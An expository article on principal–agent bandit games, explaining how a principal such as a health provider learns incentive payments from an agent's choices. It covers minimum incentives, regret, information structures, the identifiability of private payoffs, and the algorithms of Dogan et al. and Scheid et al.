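# What a principal can see of an agent's rewards, and how this limits the incentives it can learn and enforce

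## The repeated game and what each side observes

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants a task done and another party, the agent, decides how to do it. The principal may be an employer, a landlord, an insurer or a regulator. The relationship becomes difficult when the parties want different things and the agent knows something the principal does not. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that conflicting aims alone would do no harm, because if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controls the agent's behaviour completely.

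The classical theory mostly studies a principal who at least knows how likely each possible kind of agent is. A newer literature, much of it from machine learning, drops that assumption. Its principal makes offers repeatedly and learns from what follows, and how well it does depends on what it observes.

In medicine, for example, patients fail to take their drugs as prescribed about half the time, and perhaps 80% of the time for conditions with few symptoms, such as high blood pressure, according to figures collected in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023). Some health providers therefore pay patients to keep to their treatment. The provider is the principal, and wants the patient to recover while spending little on payments. The patient is the agent, and weighs better health and the money against side effects and trips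 to the clinic. The provider can often check whether the patient took the pills, but it has no comparable way to check how unpleasant the patient found them, which determines how large the payment has to be.

### One round of the game

The agent has a finite list of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. For statins, which lower cholesterol, Dogan and colleagues use four arms, from taking under 10% of the doses to taking over 80%, and let one round stand for one week. Each arm *a* has a private payoff *s_a*, which is what the arm is worth to the agent on average before any payment, and an average reward *θ_a* for the principal. A round has four steps:

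1. **Offer.** The principal announces an incentive *π_a* for each arm, which it pays only if the agent chooses that arm.
2. **Choice.** The agent picks the arm with the largest total, *s_a* + *π_a*.
3. **Rewards.** The agent receives its payoff and the incentive. The principal receives a random reward with average *θ_a* and pays what it promised.
4. **Observation.** The principal sees the chosen arm and its own net reward (its reward minus the incentive). It does not see the agent's payoff.

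At the start, the principal knows neither its own average reward from each arm nor the agent's. It can estimate its own by averaging what it receives from each arm, but it can infer the agent's only from the agent's choices. Dogan and colleagues also assume that the principal can pay enough to get the agent to choose any arm, however the agent ranks them, since otherwise the agent would refuse some arms at any permitted payment.

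*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin et al., 2024) simplifies the offer to a single payment on a single arm. A principal that wants the agent to choose a particular arm loses nothing by this, because paying for any other arm would only give the agent a reason to choose that one instead.

The choice step makes two strong assumptions, that the agent knows its own payoffs and that it is myopic, meaning it maximises its total in the current round and ignores how its choice might affect later offers. The first assumption may not hold. For example, a patient starting a new drug may not know how well it will suit them. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) and *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) study agents that must learn their payoffs by trying the arms. In the 2024 paper, the agent sees its own reward after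 each round, while the principal still sees only the arm chosen and the principal's own reward.

### The smallest payment that works

Suppose the patient has three arms: skip the medicine, take about half of it, or take nearly all of it.

| | Arm 1: skip | Arm 2: half | Arm 3: nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's private payoff | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Principal's reward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimum incentive | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
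| Principal's net reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without payment the patient skips the medicine and the provider gets 0.2. To move the patient to another arm, the provider has to make up the difference between that arm and the patient's favourite. This difference is the minimum incentive:

*c_a* = max_b *s_b* − *s_a*

The payment needed to induce arm 2 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and for arm 3 it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Arm 3 brings the provider the largest reward before payment but costs too much to induce. The best scheme pays 0.3 for arm 2 and leaves the provider with 0.5.

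The net reward from an arm can also be written as *θ_a* + *s_a* − max_b *s_b*, as Scheid and colleagues do in their analysis. The subtracted term is 0.6 for every arm, so the provider does best by targeting the arm with the largest joint total, *θ_a* + *s_a*. The totals here are 0.8, 1.1 and 1.0. A fully informed principal therefore picks the arm that is best for the two parties together and keeps everything above the 0.6 that the agent could have earned anyway.

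At a payment of exactly 0.3, the patient is indifferent between arms 1 and 2. Scheid and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way, so their principal pays slightly more than the minimum. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) follows the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, because a tiny extra payment would break the tie. The figures here use that convention.

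The provider does worse if it offers too little or too much. If it offers 0.25 for arm 2, the patient compares 0.55 with 0.6 and skips the medicine. The provider pays nothing, but it gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. If it offers 0.5 for arm 2, the patient accepts and gets 0.8 in total. The provider then nets only 0.3, because it paid 0.2 more than it needed to.

Underpaying by 0.05 costs the provider 0.3, the same as offering nothing, whereas overpaying by 0.05 would cost only 0.05. Any payment for arm 2 of at least 0.3 and less than 0.6 leaves the provider better off than no scheme. An unsure principal should therefore lean towards paying too much, and the algorithms of both Dogan and colleagues and Scheid and colleagues add a safety margin to their estimates.

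### Regret

Regret adds up such losses over time. After *T* rounds it equals *T* times the net reward of the best scheme, minus the total net reward the principal can expect from the offers it made. The best scheme here earns 0.5 a round. After a hundred weeks, a provider that offers 0.25 each week has a regret of 30, and one that offers 0.5 has a regret of 20.

A principal that never corrects its mistake has regret proportional to *T*. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The sections on algorithms and feedback cover how slowly it can grow. Analysts use regret to evaluate the principal, but the principal cannot compute it, because the calculation requires payoffs that the principal does not know.

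### Hidden actions, hidden information and rent

Laffont and Martimort distinguish two kinds of private information. Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the agent does something the principal cannot see. In an example they take from Adam Smith, French landlords complained that sharecroppers used the landlords' cattle for carting, whose profit the sharecroppers kept, instead of farming, whose profit they had to share. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal does not know the agent's costs or tastes. If a patient flushes the pills away and reports having taken them, that is hidden action, while how much nausea the pills cause is hidden information. The four-step game above has only hidden information, since the provider sees which arm the patient chose.

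Hidden information lets an agent earn a rent, meaning a surplus above what it could get without the principal. Suppose half of the provider's patients have the payoffs in the table and the other half tolerate the drug better, with payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These tolerant patients would take half their medicine for a payment of 0.1. The provider cannot tell the two groups apart, so it does best to offer everyone 0.3 for arm 2. All the patients accept, and the tolerant ones end up with 0.8, which gives them an information rent of 0.2 over the 0.6 they could get without the provider.

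Laffont and Martimort derive the same result for a firm that buys from a supplier with privately known costs. A low-cost supplier can always claim to be a high-cost one, so the buyer has to pay it an extra amount equal to the cost difference on every unit it would order from a high-cost supplier. The buyer can cut this rent by ordering less from high-cost suppliers, or nothing at all. The provider can also give up on the less tolerant patients. Once tolerant patients make up more than 60% of the total, it earns more by offering 0.1 and letting the others skip their medicine.

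Whether this rent counts as regret depends on the benchmark. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a close relative of the payment game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower of unknown type responds. They compare the leader's payoff with that of the best single commitment it could make before the follower's type is drawn. For the provider with two equal groups of patients, this benchmark is 0.5 a round. The provider would average 0.6 if it could recognise each patient on arrival, but the 0.1 difference does not count as regret because no single offer to all patients could recover it.

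The 0.2 overpayment to the single patient in the table is also a rent, but a less durable one. A myopic patient loses it as the provider tries lower offers, but a patient who looks ahead may refuse those offers in order to keep it.

### The ladder of information structures

The observation step can take several forms. The table lists them from the least to the most informative, roughly speaking.

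| Information structure | What the principal has after a round | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | A result that depends by chance on the agent's hidden action | A blood test |
| Action feedback | The chosen arm and the principal's own reward | A pill count and the savings on later care |
| Type feedback | The same, plus the kind of agent it faced | Also a label such as "tolerates the drug well" |
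| Payoff feedback | The chosen arm, its own reward and the agent's payoff from that arm, exact or noisy | Also a rating of how the week went |
| Full knowledge | The agent's payoffs from every arm, from the outset | The list (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) before the first offer |

With outcome feedback, the principal must infer the action from the outcome. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The first action always produces the outcome worth 0. The second produces the outcomes worth 1 and 7 with equal probability, and the third produces them with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. A principal that receives 1 has reason to suspect the second action, which is three times as likely as the third to produce that outcome, but it cannot be sure.

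The best contract in this example pays 3 when the outcome is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. It induces the third action and leaves the principal 3.5 on average. If the principal could see the action, it could pay 2 for it and keep 4. The agent keeps the 0.5 difference. The principal knows the agent's costs exactly, so this surplus comes from the hidden action and is not an information rent.

In the principal–agent problem of *Watch and Learn* (2015), the principal sees the agent's contribution with random noise added, but never the effort behind it. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the principal sees even less, observing only its own realised reward each round. It must also use these rewards to learn how they depend on what the agent does.

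The four-step game uses action feedback. If a provider offers 0.35 for arm 2 and the patient accepts, the provider learns that no other arm beats arm 2 by more than 0.35. If the patient refuses 0.25, the provider learns that some arm beats arm 2 by at least 0.25. The next section covers how far a principal can recover private payoffs from such inequalities.

Type feedback makes sense when different agents appear in different rounds. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) distinguishes it from action feedback in the same way as Bollini and colleagues do. How much the principal learns from a type label depends on what it already knew. Bollini and colleagues note that earlier work assumed the leader knew the payoffs of every possible type, so it could learn all of the follower's payoffs from the label. In their own setting, the leader doesn't know these payoffs in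 advance, so it can use the labels only to group past choices by type and study each group separately.

In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), a principal recommends actions to a stream of agents without paying them, and afterwards sees both the action and the agent's reward. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, study leaders who see only noisy samples of rewards. They prove that, whatever the algorithm, a gap can remain between the true value of the best commitment and any estimate from finitely many samples. This happens because two actions that are almost equally good for the follower may be worth very different amounts to the leader, and noisy samples may not show which one the follower will prefer. Unlike these leaders, a principal that can pay can break the near-tie with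 a small extra incentive.

If the principal fully knows the agent's payoffs, it is uncertain only about its own rewards. Scheid and colleagues observe that the problem then becomes an ordinary bandit problem, in which the principal knows how much it must pay the agent to choose each arm and tries the arms to find the one with the highest reward after payment.

Not every pair of information structures can be ranked, so the word "ladder" is slightly too strong. Laffont and Martimort present a test from the statistician David Blackwell. One structure ranks above another if someone with the first could reproduce the second by randomly scrambling it, which is true exactly when every decision-maker would prefer the first. Payoff feedback ranks above action feedback, since the principal can discard the payoff reading. Type feedback also ranks above action feedback.

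Neither type feedback nor payoff feedback is always more informative than the other. Both groups of patients get 0.6 from skipping their medicine, so after a skipped week even an exact payoff reading doesn't tell the provider which group a patient belongs to, while a type label does. But the provider can't learn the payoff from the label unless it already has the catalogue of each type's payoffs.

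A noisy payoff alone and an exact choice alone also cannot be ranked by how much they reveal. Suppose one provider has a pill count but no rating, and another has a rough weekly rating but no pill count. When the patient accepts 0.35 for arm 2, the first provider knows for certain that 0.35 is enough. The second has only a rough value for an arm it cannot identify, and nothing to compare it with. The pill count is clearly better for setting payments. But raising all three of the patient's payoffs by 0.2 would leave every choice unchanged, so only the rating can show whether the patient is doing well or badly overall.

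### Learning a scheme and enforcing one

A payment can depend only on what is contractible, meaning what both sides observe and a third party such as a court can verify. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize awarded to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, notes that a court may be unable to verify an action even when the principal can see it. Laffont and Martimort make the same point about circumstances such as a supplier's cost. If only the two parties learn the cost, a contract that sets different prices for low and high costs is unenforceable.

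The scheme "0.3 for arm 2" depends only on the arm, so the provider needs a pill count that would be accepted as evidence in a dispute to enforce it. The provider doesn't need a record of the patient's nausea, although one might have helped it find the figure of 0.3 sooner.

Conversely, a provider might know the patient's payoffs exactly but have no verifiable pill count. It could calculate that arm 2 is worth 0.3 to buy, but could not pay for it directly. It would have to tie payment to something like a blood test and accept the costs of paying for outcomes. More verifiable evidence would then improve the contract itself. Holmström showed in 1979 that pay should depend on an additional signal exactly when the signal adds information about the hidden action.

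The agent's payoff needs to be verifiable only if the payment varies with it, as when a patient gets extra money for a week of bad side effects. The patient's unverified report is not enough, because a patient who is paid for bad weeks has a reason to report them even when they didn't happen.

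## What choices under payments reveal about private payoffs

A provider that sees only the pill count has to work out the patient's payoffs from the offers the patient accepts and refuses. Each choice is a comparison. If the patient picks arm *a* when arm *b* was also open, then

*s_a* + *π_a* ≥ *s_b* + *π_b*

If the agent chooses *a* over *b*, then *s_a* − *s_b* ≥ *π_b* − *π_a*. The provider set both incentives, *s_a* and *s_b*, so it knows the left side. One choice therefore gives it an upper limit on *π_b* − *π_a*, the difference between the two private payoffs.

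### Differences, level and scale

Adding the same number *k* to every private payoff raises both sides of this comparison equally, so the agent's choices don't change. The principal therefore cannot learn *k* from any amount of choice data, and Dogan and colleagues design their estimator to account for this.

The principal can recover all the differences between the arms' payoffs. Suppose arm *a* beats arm *b* by 0.3 in one list of payoffs and by 0.4 in another. The principal can pay enough on these two arms that the agent won't pick any other, and pay 0.35 more for *b* than for *a*. An agent with the first list then picks *b*, and an agent with the second picks *a*. An offer like this can distinguish any two lists that differ in the gap between two arms, so only the constant common to all the payoffs stays hidden.

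The table compares the patient from the running example with two others.

| | Arm 1: skip | Arm 2: half | Arm 3: nearly all | Minimum incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patient | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| All payoffs 0.3 lower | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| All payoffs doubled | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 1.0 |

The first two patients behave identically, and the third behaves differently only because there are payments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an agent that nobody pays, and proves that its behaviour does not change when all its rewards are multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. Such an agent behaves the same with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Payments fix the scale because they are added to the agent's rewards in units the principal knows.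 When offered 0.35 for arm 2, the original patient accepts and the patient with doubled payoffs refuses.

This scale measures how much the particular agent values money. A patient who loses 30 units of comfort on arm 2 and values a dollar at 100 units will make the same choices as one who loses 3 units and values a dollar at 10. Both need 30 cents to make up for the loss, so the principal can't tell from their choices which of them suffers more.

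### When the missing level matters

Adding *k* to every private payoff changes neither the minimum incentives nor the best arm to target, so a principal that only wants to move the agent between arms does not need to learn the level.

A patient's choices among the arms don't show whether the patient would leave for another programme. Suppose a rival programme would give a patient 0.4. The original patient, paid 0.3 for arm 2, gets 0.6 in total and stays. The patient whose payoffs are 0.3 lower gets only 0.3 in total and leaves, even though both patients had responded identically to every earlier offer. The provider could treat leaving as a fourth arm and learn its value in the usual way, but it would then have to make some offers so poor that patients leave, and they might not come back.

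The level of the patient's payoffs also matters if the provider thinks a fair division gives both sides the same total. At the minimum payment for arm 2, the provider keeps 0.5. The original patient gets 0.6, which is already more than the provider, while the patient with lower payoffs gets 0.3 and would need a payment of 0.4 to match the provider. If the provider wants only to split the gain from moving off arm 1 equally, it can ignore the level. The joint gain is 0.3 with either patient, and a payment of 0.45 gives each side half of it.

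A provider also needs the level to judge how well the patient is doing. One exact reading of the patient's payoff from a single arm would be enough, since the differences then give all the other payoffs. Economists who lack such a reading often treat the reward from one "anchor" action as known. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this practice and warn that it is far from harmless. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while its estimated rewards are false. Dogan and colleagues also set the first arm's payoff to zero. This is safe for choosing payments, but it doesn't mean that skipping the medicine is worth nothing to the patient.

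### The polytope estimator

The estimator of Dogan and colleagues turns the whole history of offers and choices into one system of inequalities.

1. **Fix a reference point.** Measure every arm against arm 1, writing *d_a* = *s_a* − *s_1*, so that *d_1* = 0.
2. **Record each choice.** If the agent chose arm *i*, add the inequality *d_i* + *π_i* ≥ *d_a* + *π_a* for every other arm *a*.
3. **Keep everything.** Combine the inequalities from all past rounds with whatever bounds on the payoffs the principal knew at the start. The lists of differences that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a region with flat sides.
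4. **Pick any point in the region.** This is the estimate.

The last step is a linear programme with nothing to maximise, which a computer solves quickly. The method assumes nothing about how payoffs are distributed across patients. The region always contains the true list, because the agent chose according to that list, and each new round either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the provider knows at the start only that no two arms differ by more than 1. In the first week it offers 0.25 for arm 2, and the patient skips the medicine. This gives *d_2* ≤ −0.25 and *d_3* ≤ 0. In the second week it offers 0.35 for arm 2, and the patient accepts, which gives *d_2* ≥ −0.35. Skipping is therefore worth between 0.25 and 0.35 more to the patient than taking half the medicine, and the true difference is 0.3.

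The provider still knows only that *d_3*, the value for arm 3, is between −1 and 0. If the estimator returned −0.9, the provider would pay 0.9 to get the patient to choose arm 3, when 0.5 would have been enough. Two more offers for arm 3 would prevent such a large overpayment. The patient would refuse 0.45 and accept 0.55, which would shrink the region to a square with sides of 0.1.

When the provider offers payments for both arms at once, the patient's choice cuts the square diagonally. If the provider pays 0.6 for arm 2 and 0.85 for arm 3, the patient's totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, so the patient picks arm 3. From this choice, the provider learns that arm 3 is worth at most 0.25 less to the patient than arm 2, which rules out one corner of the square.

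### How quickly wrong estimates fail

An offer refutes an estimate when the agent does something the estimate rules out. Dogan and colleagues consider a principal that draws the incentive for every arm independently and uniformly at random from the permitted range. Their identifiability result proves that if an estimate is wrong by more than *β* on some arm, a single random offer refutes it with probability at least *αβ*², where *α* is a positive constant. If the principal keeps making such offers, every wrong estimate is eventually refuted.

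The proof treats three cases separately. In the first, the estimated favourite arm is wrong. In the other two, it is right, and the largest error in the estimate is either on another arm or on the favourite itself. The weakest of the three guarantees has the form *αβ*².

With two arms, the actual probability is easy to calculate. Suppose both incentives are random between 0 and 2, and the minimum incentive for arm 2 is estimated at 0.4 when it is really 0.3. An offer refutes the estimate if the incentive for arm 2 exceeds the one for arm 1 by between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens about 4% of the time. For an estimate of 0.5, the probability is about 8%. Doubling the error therefore roughly doubles the chance of detecting it, whereas the guarantee *αβ*² would quadruple. At least in this case, the guarantee understates the chance of detecting small errors. After 100 random offers, the chance that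 none has refuted the estimate of 0.4 is about 1.5%.

A more serious problem lies in the constant *α*, which contains a factor for every arm beyond the second. Under the assumptions of Dogan and colleagues, each factor is below one half, so going from two arms to ten cuts the guaranteed probability by a factor of more than 250. This principal needs to know how all the arms compare, so it cannot stop studying the poor ones early, as it could if it only wanted the single best arm.

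From identifiability they derive a bound on the error after *N* rounds of random offers. With *n* arms and private payoffs in a range of width *R*, the probability that the estimate is off by more than *β* is at most

(2*R*/*β*)^*n* · exp(−*α*(*N* − 1)*β*²)

The exponential term reflects the chance that one wrong estimate survives all the random offers. The first term accounts for the many wrong estimates that could survive, which Dogan and colleagues cover with a finite number of small balls. They need more balls as *β* shrinks. With enough random offers, the exponential term outweighs the first, so the estimate converges on the true differences. Under this bound, halving the error takes a little more than four times as many random offers. The next section covers the payment policy they build on this result and that policy's regret.

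### Why the payments have to vary

Only new comparisons shrink the polytope. If a provider pays nothing and the patient skips the medicine, the provider learns that the patient prefers skipping. Seeing the same choice for a thousand more weeks adds no information. Similarly, a provider that has always paid 0.35 for arm 2 knows that 0.35 is enough, but not whether 0.05 would be.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, attribute many of the impossibility results in earlier work on inferring preferences to its reliance on mostly fixed behavioural data, which often could not identify those preferences. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) similarly argues that a principal's ability to recover an agent's payoffs depends on designing informative experiments. Its algorithm alternates between incentives that probe the agent and incentives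 based on the current estimate, and its estimator uses only the informative responses.

Random offers are an inefficient way to experiment. If the provider draws offers for arm 2 at random between 0 and 1, it needs about 200 to reduce the expected gap between the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one to 0.01. It needs only seven if it chooses each offer based on the last answer.

Passive data can be enough if payments varied in the past, but often they didn't. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly changed, so past sales could not show directly how buyers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues got round this in 2022 by estimating a model of what car owners want. The model can predict behaviour under taxes Denmark has never tried, but its predictions rely on assumptions about preferences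 that variation in the tax would have tested.

Passive data are also more informative when choices vary by themselves. The standard model in Rawat and Rust's survey adds to each action's value a random shock that only the agent sees. Under the usual assumption about these shocks, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals the difference in value divided by the size of the shocks. Suppose an unpaid patient skips four weeks for every week at half dose. The difference in value is then log 4, or about 1.39, times the size of the shocks. Without payments, the provider cannot express that size in money. If a payment of 0.3 for the half dose (arm 2) makes the two choices equally frequent, the unpaid difference must be 0.3, so the size of the shocks is 0.3/1.39, or about 0.22.

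### Several agents

Choices reveal less about private payoffs when agents affect one another. Suppose two patients share a household, and the first feels 0.2 better in any week when the second takes the medicine. The first patient gets this 0.2 regardless of their own choice, so it never affects what they choose, and no payment to them will reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each agent's payoffs differ only by a function of the other agents' actions alone. With one agent, this function is the constant *k*. With two agents who have three arms each, each agent's payoffs contain three numbers the principal cannot learn, one for each arm the other agent might choose. They show that a principal who can send agents signals and pay them can learn everything else about the payoffs to any precision, and that this is enough to steer the agents.

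It is not enough to judge the result. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any finite game into parts, one of which, the nonstrategic part, consists of exactly these hidden terms. This part has no effect on a game's equilibria, the outcomes from which no player gains by deviating alone, but it does affect how good those outcomes are. The paper shows that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

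In the household, a provider that cared about both patients would pay the second patient more than that patient's own health justified, because of the benefit to the first. It could not infer the size of that benefit from either patient's choices. It would have to ask, or measure how the first patient was doing.

### Agents whose actions have later consequences

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour, normally without paying it. Each action brings a reward and affects the situation the agent faces next. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make an observed behaviour optimal, and found that it is typically large. Amin and Singh restate the result as a system of linear inequalities, so the possible rewards again form a polytope.

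That polytope always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because any behavior is optimal under it. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments on the environment can exclude this reward, but a principal who can offer payments can do so in one round. Here, the patient refused 0.25 for arm 2, which a patient indifferent between all three arms would have accepted.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much stays hidden. Their agent values some variety in its choices, so it takes good actions often and poor ones occasionally. Let *p*(*a*|*x*) be the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *x*, *λ* the weight it puts on variety, and *δ* the factor by which it discounts the future. They prove that the rewards consistent with its behaviour are exactly those of the form

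*f*(*x*, *a*) = *λ* log *p*(*a*|*x*) + *v*(*x*) − *δ* E[*v*(*x*′)]

where *x*′ is the next situation and *v* can be any function at all. Here *v*(*x*) is the total value the agent expects from situation *x* onwards, and behaviour says nothing directly about it. With *m* situations and *n* actions there are *mn* rewards to find. The probabilities supply *m*(*n* − 1) independent numbers, so *m* remain free. The repeated payment game has a single situation, which is why only one constant is missing there.

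The ambiguity arises because behaviour depends on both present and future rewards. A patient may keep taking a drug because it is barely unpleasant, or because it is very unpleasant but the patient puts a high value on staying well. Both explanations fit the same pill counts, but they lead to different predictions if a new version of the drug makes it safe to miss a week. Rawat and Rust note that, in general, rewards that fit observed behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. Some predictions are the same under all of these rewards, and researchers have worked out conditions that identify them.

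Payments do not remove this ambiguity. A one-week bonus for arm 2 measures the whole difference between taking the medicine and skipping it, including the later consequences the patient expects. The provider can keep using the figure as long as those expectations stay the same.

Observing the agent under different conditions helps identify its rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reveal those rewards up to one constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which an analyst can check. According to Cao and colleagues, determining the constant would require directly observing the agent's reward or total value in at least one situation.

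Amin and Singh go further and let the observer redesign the environment. Their procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in a third state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The observer uses the odds to measure rewards, as the provider uses money. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where the largest reward was 10, even the best method restricted to a single environment misestimated the reward of some square by more than 5.

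### Exact choices against noisy payoffs

Suppose the provider could see a noisy measure of the patient's payoff each week, and compare this with what it learns from choices. To learn from choices, the provider starts by knowing only that the minimum incentive lies between 0 and 1. Each week it offers the midpoint of the remaining range, then keeps the lower half if the patient accepts and the upper half if the patient refuses. For the original patient, the offers are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.313, 0.281, 0.297 and 0.305. After seven weeks the provider knows that the minimum incentive lies between 0.297 and 0.305, an interval of width 1/128.

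Averaging payoffs takes far longer. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of *m* independent readings between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by 0.01 or more: it is at most 2 exp(−2*m* · 0.01²). This bound falls to 5% when *m* is about 18,400, which would take about 350 years for each arm at one reading a week.

| | Exact choices | Noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds for a precision of 0.01 | 7 per difference | About 18,400 per arm |
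| Certainty | Complete, if the agent never errs | 95% |
| Gives the level | No | Yes |
| Needs varied payments | Yes | Only to get the agent to try each arm |

Hoeffding's figure is for the worst case. If the readings had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 would be enough, and if they were exact, one would be enough. Once choices have revealed the differences, the provider can also subtract them from the readings, so that every reading from every arm helps to estimate the same missing constant.

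Choices reveal so much here because the model assumes that the patient, whose experience varies from week to week, already knows the averages and chooses by them without error. The provider can therefore learn from the choices without having to average out the weekly variation.

The method is fragile if that assumption fails. Suppose the patient would accept 0.5 for arm 2 but forgets the pills in the first week. The provider concludes that the minimum incentive is above 0.5. The patient accepts all six later offers, the search ends at about 0.51, and the provider overpays by 0.2 a week without seeing anything inconsistent. In the polytope estimator, one mistake can permanently exclude the true list or leave no list that fits.

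Occasional errors are easy to correct. If the patient errs one week in ten, the provider can repeat each offer five times and go with the majority response, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. The search then takes 35 weeks. Errors that become more common as the patient nears indifference are harder to correct, because that is where the provider needs accurate answers. For the patient with random shocks, who skips four weeks for every week at half dose, estimating the difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take roughly 7,200 weeks, even if every offer were close to the right amount. Choices then lose most of their advantage over noisy payoffs, because that advantage came more from their being exact than from their being choices.

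An agent that is still learning breaks the assumption in another way. Zhang and colleagues show that the halving search fails against a no-regret agent because its choices depend on past payments as well as current ones. If such an agent has so far done much better than its best fixed action would have, it can choose almost anything for a long stretch and still count as no-regret, so a refusal may not mean that the current offer is too low. They instead keep lowering the payment on whichever arm the agent plays and raising the payments on the others. The average payments settle where the agent is indifferent between all its arms, so the differences in payment offset the differences in its private payoffs. For the original patient, the average payment would end up 0.3 higher on arm 2 than on arm 1, and 0.5 higher on arm 3 than on arm 1.

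An agent can also mislead the principal with consistent choices. If it chooses in every round as if it had some other fixed list of payoffs, the estimator will converge on that list instead of its true payoffs.

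## Learning incentives when the agent knows its own payoffs

A provider that only wants to study the patient can make the most informative offers, but one that also cares about its net reward has to limit refused offers and overpayments while it learns, because each adds to its regret. It needs to learn both the patient's minimum incentives and its own average rewards. The theorems for this problem assume action feedback and a myopic patient who knows their own payoffs, which never change.

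### Exploring with random offers

In Dogan and colleagues' policy, the principal makes some offers at random and bases the others on its current estimates. Bandit researchers call this approach ε-greedy.

1. In each of the first *n* rounds, the principal offers the largest permitted incentive on one arm and nothing on the others. This gives it one reward from each of the *n* arms.
2. In each later round *t*, it explores with probability *m*/*t*, where *m* is a number it fixes in advance. To explore, it draws the incentive for every arm at random from the permitted range.
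3. In the remaining rounds, it uses the polytope estimator to work out each arm's minimum incentive, and adds a safety margin of 2*β*. It then makes this offer on the arm with the highest estimated net reward.

The margin is 2*β* because a minimum incentive is the difference between two estimated payoffs, and each of them may be off by *β*. After *N* random offers, the principal uses

*β* = √( log(*N* − 1) / (*α*(*N* − 1)) )

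where *α* is the constant in the guarantee that random offers refute wrong estimates. Dogan and colleagues state that the policy's regret is at most

(8/√*α*) · √(*T* log *T*)

plus terms that grow no faster than √*T*.

The number of arms affects the leading term through *α*, which shrinks by more than half with each arm beyond the second. Going from two arms to ten multiplies the leading term by more than 16, and going to 22 multiplies it by more than 1,000. The number of arms also affects the payments, because the principal uses *α* to set its margin. If *α* were 0.01, the margin after 100 random offers would be 4.3, more than twice the largest incentive any arm could require if the agent's payoffs span a range of 2. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 530,000 random offers.

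The stated bound is also hard to reconcile with how rarely the principal explores. With *m* = 19, one of the values Dogan and colleagues simulate, the principal makes only about 138 random offers in 10,000 rounds. That number grows with log *T*, so the margin shrinks very slowly, and a principal that pays it in nearly every round loses an amount almost proportional to *T*. The leading term in the bound equals the sum of the margins if *N* grew in proportion to *t*, but then the losses from random offers would also be proportional to *T*. Making about *T*^(2/3) random offers balances the two losses and gives a regret of order *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which seems a safer estimate of what this kind of exploration can achieve.

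### Binary search followed by an ordinary bandit algorithm

Scheid and colleagues' Incentivized Principal-Agent Algorithm (IPA) searches for each arm's minimum incentive separately instead of making random offers. They assume that the agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the minimum incentives do too.

1. For each arm, the principal runs the halving search from the previous section, starting with limits of 0 and 1. After log₂ *T* rounds, rounded up, the limits are at most 1/*T* apart.
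2. The principal sets its payment for the arm at the upper limit plus 1/*T*. This exceeds the minimum incentive by at most 2/*T*, and the extra 1/*T* ensures that the agent is never indifferent.
3. For the remaining rounds, the principal runs any standard bandit algorithm. The algorithm selects an arm, the principal offers that arm's payment, and the agent accepts. The principal then gives the algorithm its reward minus the payment as the result of that round.

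The last step works because the agent now does whatever the principal asks. Each arm behaves like an ordinary slot machine that pays the principal's average reward minus a fixed fee. One suitable algorithm is UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each arm's average result, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total.

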